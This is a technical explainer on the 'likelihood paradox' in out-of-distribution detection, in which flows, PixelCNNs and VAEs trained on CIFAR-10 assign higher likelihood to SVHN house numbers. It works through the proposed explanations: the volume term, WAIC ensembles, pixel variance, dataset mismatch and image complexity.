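# Why generative models can give higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data: CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and the proposed explanations

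## What a likelihood is, and why a low one was expected to mark unfamiliar inputs

A generative model is a statistical description of data, learned from examples, that a computer can use to generate new examples of the same kind. Many generative models also assign any input a number, called its likelihood, that measures how well the input fits the description. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. OOD detection is the task of identifying OOD inputs.

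A generative model learns what ordinary inputs look like, so a low likelihood seems like a natural way to detect unfamiliar ones. But in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves.

### Density, likelihood and bits per dimension

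A model of this kind treats an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255. An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A probability density is a function p(x) that spreads a total probability of one over that space.

A probability density gives a probability only when integrated over a region, so its value at a single point is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 has density 2 everywhere in that interval. Densities also depend on units. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0–256 to the range 0–1 multiplies every density by 256 for each of the 3,072 dimensions, without making any image more probable.

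In the literature on OOD detection, the likelihood of an input is the density that a trained model assigns to it. Nalisnick and colleagues and most later authors use the term even for inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers work with the logarithm of the likelihood because densities over thousands of dimensions are too large or too small to write down.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the average log-likelihood of the training data. This amounts to minimising the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the true density of the data and the model's density, which measures how poorly the model's density approximates the true one. The divergence equals the average of −log p(x) over the data minus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the parameters. The average includes only in-distribution inputs.

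Because pixel values are whole numbers, a continuous density can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods, even on test images, by placing ever narrower and higher spikes on those numbers. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the usual remedy, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel value. The log-density, averaged over the noise, then cannot exceed the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the small cube containing all noisy versions of the image. The negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is the number of bits that a lossless compressor built on the model would need for the image.

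Dividing this cost by the number of pixel values gives the customary unit:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D, with D = 3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image.

Fewer bits per dimension means a higher likelihood. A model that treats all 256 values as equally probable needs exactly 8 bits per dimension. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) reported 3.14 for its PixelCNN on test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. That is about 9,650 bits for a whole image, compared with 24,576 for the uniform model.

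Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to enormous ratios of density. Suppose one such image scores 3.4 bits per dimension and another 2.4. The gap is 1 bit per dimension across 3,072 dimensions, or 3,072 bits in total, so the second image has a density 2³⁰⁷² times as high, a number with 925 digits. Even a gap of 0.01 bits per dimension comes to about 31 bits, a factor of nearly two billion. But whether a gap is useful for detection depends on how widely the scores vary among images of the same kind.

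### Three families of model

An autoregressive model breaks the probability of an image into a chain of predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

PixelCNN, a model by van den Oord and colleagues, processes an image's pixels row by row. For each colour value, a neural network outputs 256 probabilities, one for each possible value, based on nearby values that come earlier in the order. Masks inside the network block access to all other values. Multiplying the probabilities assigned to the actual values gives the model's exact probability for the image. The model computes all these predictions in parallel when scoring an existing image, but it has to generate a new image one value at a time.

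A variational autoencoder, or VAE, starts from hidden variables z with a simple distribution. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe it as two coupled networks: a decoder, which turns z into a distribution over images, and an encoder, which estimates what z could have produced a given image. The likelihood is an integral over every possible z,

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz,

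and with a neural network as decoder this integral has no workable exact solution. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). A likelihood quoted for a VAE is a bound or an estimate, and Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review written for particle physicists, warn that the bound may lie well below the true value.

A normalizing flow avoids the integral. It is an invertible function f that maps each image x to a point z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions, such that the training data, once mapped, look like draws from a simple density q, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the likelihood exactly:

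log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here J(x) is the Jacobian of f, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The first part, the latent term, depends on where f maps the image in the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches space around x.

A one-dimensional example shows how the volume term works. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and let f(x) = 2x, which turns it into a standard Gaussian. The standard Gaussian has density 0.40 at 0. Because f doubles lengths, the formula multiplies this by 2, which gives 0.80, the correct density for the narrower curve at x = 0. The stretching adds 1 bit to the base-2 log-density. A flow has to spread out crowded data to make them look Gaussian, and this stretching raises the density it assigns to them. A flow that doubled lengths in all 3,072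 directions would gain 3,072 bits from the volume term alone.

Computing the determinant of an arbitrary 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for every image would be far too slow. Flows such as RealNVP and Glow therefore consist largely of coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input in two, copies one part unchanged, and uses that part to compute a scale and a shift for the other:

x₁ → exp(s(x₂)) · x₁ + t(x₂)

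The functions s and t can be neural networks of any complexity, because inverting the layer never requires inverting them. The layer adds the sum of the values of s to the volume term, so a layer that only shifts adds zero.

Nalisnick and colleagues left generative adversarial networks out of their comparison because these models have no tractable likelihood. Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, obtain a likelihood differently.

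### The datasets

A few public image collections recur in nearly all the experiments.

| Dataset | Contents | Form |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, among them dogs, horses and trucks | 32 × 32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in a hundred narrower classes of animals, plants, people, objects and scenes, with no class in common with CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour |
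| SVHN | Digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers | 32 × 32, colour |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, light on black | 28 × 28, grey |
| FashionMNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags on black | 28 × 28, grey |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | Colour, shrunk to match the other set |
| ImageNet | More than a million photographs of animals, objects and scenes | Colour, often shrunk to 32 × 32 |

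Comparisons pair datasets whose images have the same shape, such as SVHN with CIFAR-10 and MNIST with FashionMNIST. For a fair comparison, the in-distribution images come from the test set, because a model usually fits its training images a little better. PixelCNN, for example, scored 3.08 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 training images and 3.14 on the test images.

An image's likelihood also depends on how the image was resized. The Row LSTM, a recurrent relative of PixelCNN, reached 3.07 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 but 3.86, a lower likelihood, on ImageNet images of the same size. Van den Oord and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the greater variety of ImageNet and partly to their resizing method, which left the ImageNet images less blurry and so made neighbouring pixels harder to predict from one another.

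### Bishop's proposal

The idea of using low density to flag unfamiliar inputs is much older than these models. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) noted that industrial users had no good way to show that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error, and demonstrated a procedure for measuring novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

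*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) states the rule associated with this proposal as a threshold λ. The rule accepts an input x if p(x) > λ and rejects it otherwise. One might set λ so that the accepted region holds 95% of the probability, which would wrongly reject one ordinary input in twenty. The rule makes sense for a classifier because it has had few examples to learn from where the density of training inputs is low, so its answers there deserve little trust.

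The rule also seemed plausible because a density must integrate to one. If training raises the density on the training images, it must lower the density elsewhere, and images unlike anything in the training set should end up with low density. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, illustrates the expected result with a model of cars and trucks that gives low density to a picture of a deer. Early evidence was encouraging as well. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) recounts a test in which a density model of four classes picked out examples of a fifth, though its inputs had only 16 dimensions.

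*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, still presents −log p(x) as an OOD score. Its justification is that points outside the training set would have zero density and hence a very large or infinite score, though it adds that density estimation is hard and the model may be misspecified. Actual image models do not give these points zero density. A flow with a Gaussian base gives every possible image a density above zero, so the score's usefulness depends on how much density the model gives to unfamiliar images.

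The budget argument constrains only the total probability, so it doesn't guarantee low density on images of house numbers. Almost all the points in a space of 3,072 dimensions look like static, and density can fall on nearly all of them while still rising on house numbers. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) makes this precise. Given any density that is finite on the training images, one can construct another that agrees with it on every training image, still integrates to one, and is as high as one likes on a chosen set of OOD images. This is possible because even a very tall spike in density holds almost no probability if it is narrow enough.

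Theis and colleagues consider a mixture that draws from a good image model 1% of the time and from a bad one, such as white noise, the other 99%. Its log-likelihood on real images is lower than the good model's by at most log₂ 100, which is about 6.6 bits per image, or 0.002 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. By the same arithmetic, a model that put 1% of its probability on house numbers would lose at most about 0.015 bits per training photograph, which is too little to notice in a training curve.

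### Scoring a detector, and two ways to fail

Researchers grade such a rule by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on choosing one threshold. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false detections as the threshold moves. The area is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input.

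Suppose three in-distribution images score 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9 bits per dimension, and two OOD images score 3.6 and 4.2. The in-distribution image has the lower score, and so the higher likelihood, in five of the six possible pairs, all except 3.9 against 3.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where chance is 0.5. It would be 1, meaning perfect detection by low likelihood, if the OOD images had scored 4.5 and 4.8, and 0 if they had scored 2.2 and 2.5. Only the order of the scores affects the AUROC, so a gap of one bit has the same effect as the 3,072-bit gap in the earlier example if both sort the images identically.

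In the last of those cases, inversion, OOD inputs systematically receive higher likelihood than in-distribution inputs, and the AUROC falls towards 0. The standard example is a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. The score is still informative, since reversing the rule would separate the two sets. But this requires knowing beforehand that the unfamiliar inputs will score high, and the detector is meant to catch inputs that nobody foresaw.

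Overlap is a different failure, in which the likelihoods of the two sets nearly coincide, no threshold separates them, and the AUROC is near 0.5. The standard example is a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100. The order of the likelihoods isn't reversed, so flipping it wouldn't help, and no rescaling of the likelihood can separate the two sets. Nalisnick and colleagues found that CIFAR-100 received modestly higher likelihoods than the training data, but under a model trained on ImageNet.

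## House numbers scored by a model trained on CIFAR-10

In October 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues tested Bishop's proposal on several leading density models. Their main experiment used Glow, a normalizing flow, which they trained on CIFAR-10. Glow gave far higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

### The measurements

The Glow model in this experiment was smaller than the published one so that it would fit on a single graphics processor. It was nearly as good, needing 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images, against 3.35 for the full model. A greyscale version of the experiment used a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

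| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |

The gap between the CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. A lossless compressor built on this model would need roughly 10,640 bits for an average CIFAR-10 test image and 7,340 for an average house number, even though the model was trained only on CIFAR-10. The gap between the CIFAR-10 training and test images is only 0.078 bits per dimension, which is too small for overfitting to explain the result.

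A Glow model trained on SVHN reached 2.057 bits per dimension on the SVHN test images. The model trained on CIFAR-10, whose images show only animals and vehicles, was just a third of a bit per dimension worse on the same images.

A few extreme images can distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted the likelihoods of all the images. The whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 distribution. This inversion also appeared with other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to its own training data. So did a Glow trained on ImageNet, which also assigned modestly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

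The effect occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gave lower likelihood to CIFAR-10, and a Glow trained on MNIST gave lower likelihood to FashionMNIST, consistent with Bishop's rule. Any explanation has to account for this asymmetry. A general tendency of flows to assign too high a likelihood to unfamiliar images can't explain it, because that would produce the inversion in both directions.

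RealNVP, a flow that predates Glow, showed the same effect, as did a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder in both the CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST experiments. The PixelCNN has no volume term and assigns each image a probability instead of a density, so neither the volume term nor the properties of densities can be the general cause.

*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the same inversion. Later work has found it with newer flows. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) used flow matching, which trains a flow to turn noise gradually into images by following a learned velocity field. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) used a Residual Flow, which has invertible residual layers instead of coupling layers. The table gives the AUROC of plain likelihood in each case.

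| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, Choi and colleagues | 0.075 | – |
| Flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.980 |
| Residual Flow, Kim and Yoon | 0.026 | 0.997 |

The same score that fails so badly in one direction is close to perfect in the other.

### Which term of the likelihood rises

Nalisnick and colleagues then studied flows because one can inspect their latent and volume terms separately. For the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN images scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the latent term, roughly as one would hope. The volume term differed much more and favored SVHN, because Glow stretched space more around SVHN images. This outweighed their slightly lower latent scores.

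The volume term was also suspect on theoretical grounds. Maximising it rewards a flow for being sensitive to small changes in its input, whereas much earlier work had improved neural networks by penalising that sensitivity. If a flow stretches no direction by more than a factor L, its volume term can be as large as D log L, a limit that rises with the number of dimensions D. Glow's published code restricts the scale factors in its coupling layers to values between 0 and 1, so these layers can compress space but never stretch it. The inversion persisted with that version too.

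A more direct test was to build a flow whose volume term is the same for every image. In this constant-volume Glow, the coupling layers only shift their inputs, so they add zero to the volume term. The other layers that matter, called 1 × 1 convolutions, multiply the channel values at each position by a fixed matrix U. Each contributes

H · W · log |det U|

for an input H positions high and W wide. This number depends on the learned matrix but not on the image. SVHN still received higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. With the volume term constant, the whole difference had to come from the latent term, on which the ordinary Glow had ranked SVHN slightly lower.

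In an ordinary Glow, most of the difference in likelihood therefore appears in the volume term. That term isn't the underlying cause, because the difference still appears elsewhere in the likelihood when the architecture prevents the volume term from varying.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, measured how far the volume term dominates within a single dataset. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by their likelihood under Glow and compared this order with the order that each term gives alone. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.9975 for the volume term and 0.588 for the latent term. They suggest that the latent term varies little because it depends mainly on an image's distance from the centre of the Gaussian, which is about the same for nearly all samples in high dimensions, while the volume term has no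 similar constraint.

How much each of the two terms contributes to the difference also varies between implementations. In the Glow models of Choi and colleagues, SVHN images were closer to the centre of the latent distribution than CIFAR-10 images, so the latent term was also higher for SVHN.

### Training time and ensembles

Stopping Glow's training at any earlier point would not have removed the inversion. Nalisnick and colleagues tracked the bits per dimension of CIFAR-10 and SVHN during training, and the two curves never crossed.

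Another possibility was that a single set of learned parameters is unreliable away from the training data. Ensembles of classifiers were known to be less overconfident on strange inputs than single classifiers. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained five Glow models from different random starting points and averaged their likelihoods:

p(x) = [p₁(x) + p₂(x) + p₃(x) + p₄(x) + p₅(x)] / 5

Averaging the densities of five models hardly changed the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. This is unsurprising, because an average of five positive numbers is at least a fifth of the largest. The ensemble's log-likelihood for an image is therefore within log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of the highest log-likelihood from any single model. If four models gave a house number a low likelihood and the fifth gave it a high one, the ensemble's likelihood would still be high, so averaging does not penalise disagreement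 between the models.

Choi and colleagues proposed a score that does. The Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, or WAIC, comes from statistics, where it estimates how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. Applied to an ensemble, it is the mean of the models' log-likelihoods for an image minus their variance:

WAIC(x) = mean of log pₘ(x) − variance of log pₘ(x)

The idea is that models trained on the same photographs should assign similar likelihoods to photographs like these, but their likelihoods should differ more or less at random for images unlike the training data. A low WAIC marks an input as OOD.

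Choi and colleagues also trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the likelihood of a single model gave an AUROC of 0.075, and WAIC gave 1.00. Using WAIC instead of likelihood also raised the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.997 on CelebA and from 0.938 to 0.956 on small ImageNet images. But WAIC did not separate upside-down CIFAR-10 images from upright ones (AUROC 0.504), and for variational autoencoders trained on FashionMNIST, it raised the AUROC on MNIST only from 0.423 to 0.766.

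The researchers who tried WAIC on SVHN were puzzled that it worked. In a toy example, they fitted ten Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian and found that WAIC fell steadily with distance from the centre, just as likelihood does. Their Glow models mapped SVHN images towards the centre, so WAIC should have scored them as in-distribution. They conjectured that the likelihood of SVHN images depends heavily on a model's initialization and settings, and that the five models therefore happened to disagree about them.

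The gap of 3,300 bits is about 2,290 in natural-log units. To cancel it, the variance across models has to be 2,290 higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 48, or 0.02 bits per dimension. The ranking therefore reverses once the models disagree by this very small amount.

The WAIC score also depends on the unit of log-likelihood, which makes it a fragile detector even where it works. Changing the unit multiplies the mean by a conversion factor and the variance by the square of that factor. In bits per dimension, the same disagreement would contribute a variance of about 0.0005, negligible beside a gap of 1.075.

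Attempts to reproduce WAIC's reported performance have failed. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, reported that they could not do so with their own Glow models. Bomatter and colleagues tested WAIC with five flow-matching models. It raised the AUROC for SVHN from plain likelihood's 0.105 to 0.332, but a value below 0.5 means the ranking is still inverted. For models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, where plain likelihood had worked, WAIC lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.745.

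Bomatter and colleagues found that the variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN largely overlapped, so the penalty provided little information. They suspect that flow matching produces more stable likelihoods than Glow does. That may be part of the reason, but it can't explain the earlier failure, which involved Glow.

*Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) describes a related failure in models trained on CIFAR-10. An autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A Bayesian autoencoder has a distribution over its weights instead of a single setting, so the log-likelihood of each image has a variance. The models reconstructed SVHN images closely, and the variance of the log-likelihood did not identify those images as OOD. The suggested reason is that the models had learned to copy whatever they received, so the log-likelihood varied little from one setting of the weights to another.

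### The argument that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10

Nalisnick and colleagues also proposed an explanation based on the spread of pixel values. For example, suppose a one-dimensional Gaussian model with mean 0 and variance 1 is fitted to data with that mean and variance. Its log-density at x is a constant minus x²/2. Since x² averages 1 over the data it was fitted to, the average log-density is the constant minus 0.5. For other data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25, the average is the constant minus 0.125, which is higher because these data lie closer to the peak.

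When the model is fitted to the narrow data instead, it gives that data the higher likelihood, as expected. The log-density of a Gaussian with variance 0.25 is a constant minus 2x², which averages the constant minus 0.5 on the narrow data and the constant minus 2 on the wider data. The narrow set therefore scores higher under both models, the same asymmetry as in the experiments.

To extend this to images, let p\* be the distribution of the training data and q another distribution. Inversion means that the average of log p(x) over q exceeds its average over p\*. Near a reference image x₀, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the log-density by a constant, a slope and a curvature:

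log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + g · (x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of log p at x₀, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Averaging over each distribution and subtracting removes the constant:

mean over q − mean over p\* ≈ g · (μ_q − μ_p) + ½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p)]

where μ stands for the mean image of each distribution, Σ for the covariance matrix of its pixel values and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two distributions have the same mean, the slope drops out. What remains depends on how sharply the log-density curves and on how the spreads of the two datasets differ.

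In a constant-volume Glow, the volume term has no curvature because it doesn't depend on the image, while the Gaussian log-density curves downwards in every direction. If one also ignores correlations between pixels, only the variance of each pixel value matters. Nalisnick and colleagues summed these variances over the 1,024 positions in each colour channel, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

| Channel | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Difference |
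|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 49.6 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| Green | 52.7 | 59.2 | 6.5 |
| Blue | 53.6 | 68.1 | 14.5 |

The predicted advantage of SVHN in average log-likelihood is then

(1 / 2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian and each α combines the learned 1 × 1 convolution weights for one channel. Squares cannot be negative, so the expression is never below zero, whatever the model has learned. In their phrase, SVHN simply "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

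Several earlier observations fit this formula. The sign does not depend on the parameters, so longer training or an ensemble should make no difference, and neither made any. Replacing the Gaussian with another latent density whose logarithm curves downwards, such as a Laplace or logistic density, would not help either. ImageNet has a larger pixel variance than CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and a model trained on it assigned all three higher likelihoods than its own data. The highest went to SVHN, which has the smallest variance.

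If low variance raises likelihood, shrinking the variance of a set of images should make them more likely. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by graying the images, which moves every pixel value towards the middle value of 128. The likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose.

Bomatter and colleagues report a similar effect when testing their flow-matching model on a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. When they treated images with altered contrast as OOD, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.19, so these images mostly received higher likelihoods than the originals.

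Graying brings all pixel values closer to 128, which lowers the variance but also brings neighbouring pixels closer to each other and so weakens every edge and texture. Either change could cause the rise in likelihood. In the experiments of Bomatter and colleagues, Gaussian blur, which mainly removes fine detail and leaves the large areas of light and dark in place, gave an AUROC of 0.20, almost the same as contrast. Glow assigns a constant image a higher likelihood than it assigns to any real photograph Nalisnick and colleagues tested.

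The derivation also needs assumptions that hold only in part:

- *Equal means.* The mean pixel values of SVHN all lie within the range of those of CIFAR-10, but at a given position the two can differ by as much as 38 of the 256 brightness levels. The slope term is then not exactly zero.
- *A local expansion.* The approximation is accurate only near the mean image. The variances in the table imply that a CIFAR-10 pixel value typically lies about a quarter of the full brightness range away from its mean, so real photographs are not near it.
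- *Constant volume.* The formula does not cover an ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies from image to image and supplies most of SVHN's advantage.
- *No correlations and no bending.* The derivation treats both covariance matrices as diagonal, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. It also sets the flow's own second derivatives to zero. But the shifts in a coupling layer come from a neural network and feed into later layers, so the complete map generally does bend.

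Nalisnick and colleagues themselves called the expansion a crude approximation. Its best support was that it agreed with their observations, but this is weak evidence when an explanation based on another property of the images, such as a lack of fine detail, would predict the same results.

### Faint noise on the house numbers

Lu and colleagues added a small amount of random Gaussian noise to the SVHN images and scored them again with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noisy house numbers had lower likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the noise raised the average variance of an SVHN pixel value only from 0.05023 to 0.05027. The CIFAR-10 average is 0.06262, and SVHN still had the lower variance in every colour channel. If the argument from variance were right, the noisy SVHN images should still have had the higher likelihoods.

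The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, which does not match its other figures. Independent noise adds its variance to that of the pixels, so this would have raised the total from 0.05023 to 0.05663, but the paper reports 0.05027. A standard deviation of 0.0064 means a variance of about 0.00004, which accounts for the reported total. The printed number is therefore almost certainly the standard deviation. Noise of that size is 1.6 of the 256 brightness levels and would be hard to see. The conclusion holds either way, because 0.05663 is also below the variance of CIFAR-10.

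An experiment by Kim and Yoon supports this correction. They added noise with standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.02 to SVHN and measured how well a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 detected the noisy images. The AUROC started near zero, rose steadily and came close to 1 once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. A Glow trained on CelebA showed the same pattern. Kim and Yoon attribute the change to the entropy that noise adds to the house numbers. A standard deviation of 0.0064 is in the range where the ranking reverses, whereas a variance of 0.0064 would mean a standard deviation of 0.08, four times the strongest noise they tried.

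Lu and colleagues conclude that differences in variance cannot explain the inversion, and that a local expansion around the mean is too coarse to describe real images. The first conclusion follows if variance means the variance of individual pixel values. The noise test alone does not establish the second, because it mainly tests the assumption that pixels are uncorrelated.

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to see this. Suppose that in the training photographs each has a variance of 0.06 and that the two are nearly always equal. One can describe the pair by its sum and its difference, each divided by √2. Let the sum have a variance of 0.1199 and the difference a variance of 0.0001. A Gaussian model fitted to these data has an average log-density of

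constant − ½ (variance of sum / 0.1199 + variance of difference / 0.0001)

For the photographs this is the constant minus 1. Suppose that in the house numbers each pixel has a variance of 0.05, the sum has a variance of 0.0999, and the difference again has a variance of 0.0001. Their average is then the constant minus 0.917, which is higher than the photographs' average, as the variance argument predicts.

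Adding noise with a variance of 0.00004 to each pixel of the house numbers barely changes the variance of the sum but raises the variance of the difference from 0.0001 to 0.00014. The average log-likelihood of the house numbers falls to the constant minus 1.117, below that of the photographs, even though the variance of each pixel rises only from 0.05 to 0.05004.

The second-order expansion is exact for a Gaussian model, so a second-order account can reproduce the reversal if it includes correlations. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are normally so similar that a model learns to treat small differences between them as very informative, and noise creates such differences everywhere. The likelihoods from Bomatter and colleagues show the same sensitivity in photographs. Adding any of the four kinds of noise in their set of corruptions to CIFAR-10 images gave an AUROC of 1.00.

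Differences between neighbouring pixels affect the likelihood much more than the overall spread of pixel values does, and channel variances measure only the overall spread. The smaller spread of SVHN's pixel values therefore does not explain why it scores highly.

### A mismatch within SVHN

SVHN has a defect that affects some of these comparisons. Its training and test images should come from the same distribution, but Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* that they do not. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the means and covariances of features that a pretrained classifier extracts from two sets of images. A lower distance means the sets are more similar. The distance was 3.3 between two random subsets of the SVHN training images, but 16.7 between a training subset and a test subset. For CIFAR-10,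 both distances were about 5.2.

SVHN's test images appear to come from the same range as its training images but to include a larger share of easy ones. Xiao and colleagues trained a diffusion model and two variational autoencoders on SVHN. The diffusion model and one of the autoencoders gave clearly higher likelihood to the test images than to the training images, although one would expect the training images to score slightly higher. When the researchers pooled all the images and split them again at random, the training images did score higher. They published this new split as SVHN-Remix. Classifiers performed about equally well on both versions, which may be why the problem went unnoticed for so long.

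The mismatch matters most for likelihoods from models trained on SVHN. Their test scores, such as Glow's 2.057 bits per dimension, can overstate how good the models are. When such a model is used to detect CIFAR-10 images, the SVHN test images are easier than the training data, which probably inflates AUROCs like the 0.980 and 0.997 above.

Detectors that compare an image's likelihood with the average over the training data can also wrongly flag easy test images, because their likelihoods can be far from that average. The effect may be small in practice. In 2019 experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, a test of this type using a Glow model trained on SVHN wrongly rejected 2% of batches of 25 SVHN test images, compared with an intended rate of 1%.

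The defect cannot have caused the inversion in a model trained on CIFAR-10, because that model is not trained on SVHN, but it may affect the size of the gap. Researchers usually score the SVHN test images, and the harder training images would probably get somewhat lower likelihoods.

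## Constant images, noise and file sizes: the effect of image complexity

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives its highest likelihoods to constant images. In tests by Nalisnick and colleagues, a uniform mid-grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, compared with averages of 2.389 for SVHN images and 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test images. An all-black image scored 0.339 under their Glow model trained on FashionMNIST. Images with random pixel values scored 15.773 under the CIFAR-10 model and 8.686 under the FashionMNIST model. Storing a random image uncompressed takes 8 bits per dimension, so a compressor built on either model would make the file larger.

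The likelihoods of house numbers fall between those of the grey image and the photographs. Many house numbers show a plain digit on a plain background, so likelihood may follow a scale from plain images to busy ones. The grey image's high likelihood doesn't establish this by itself, because mid-grey is also close to the mean image of CIFAR-10, where the argument from pixel variance predicts the highest likelihood.

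### Twelve datasets and pooled noise

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on twelve datasets in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10, then scored images from every dataset at 32 by 32 pixels, copying grey images into all three colour channels. They made two of the datasets, Constant and Noise. Each Constant image is a single random colour, and each Noise image has an independent random value at every position. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per dimension under PixelCNN++, where lower means more likely.

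| Dataset | Contents | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Single random colours | 0.25 |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters | 0.43 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing | 0.83 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10 (test) | Animals and vehicles | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, people, objects | 2.27 |
| CelebA | Faces | 2.42 |
| FaceScrub | Faces | 2.43 |
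| TinyImageNet | Objects and scenes | 2.51 |
| TrafficSign | Road signs | 2.51 |
| Noise | Random values | 8.22 |

Serrà and colleagues label their likelihoods as bits per dimension, but these averages are probably in natural-log units. Their CIFAR-10 average of 2.21 would be far better than the original PixelCNN's 3.14 if it were in bits, but 2.21 natural-log units is 3.19 bits. The choice of unit does not change the order of the averages.

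The sets at the top are plain, and those near the bottom are colourful and detailed. The position of Constant also counts against the variance argument. A brightness drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, higher than the CIFAR-10 average of 0.063. If low pixel variance raised likelihood, random single colours should have scored below the photographs.

A second experiment varied complexity gradually. Serrà and colleagues divided images of random noise into square blocks and replaced every value in a block with the block's average. They used blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, so the images ranged from the original noise to a single colour. Under both Glow and PixelCNN++, the likelihood rose steadily with block size.

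They concluded that complexity must be responsible because nothing else had changed. But averaging also reduces contrast. The average of four independent values has a quarter of their variance, and the average of 1,024 values is almost always close to mid-grey. So the rise in likelihood alone fits the variance argument just as well.

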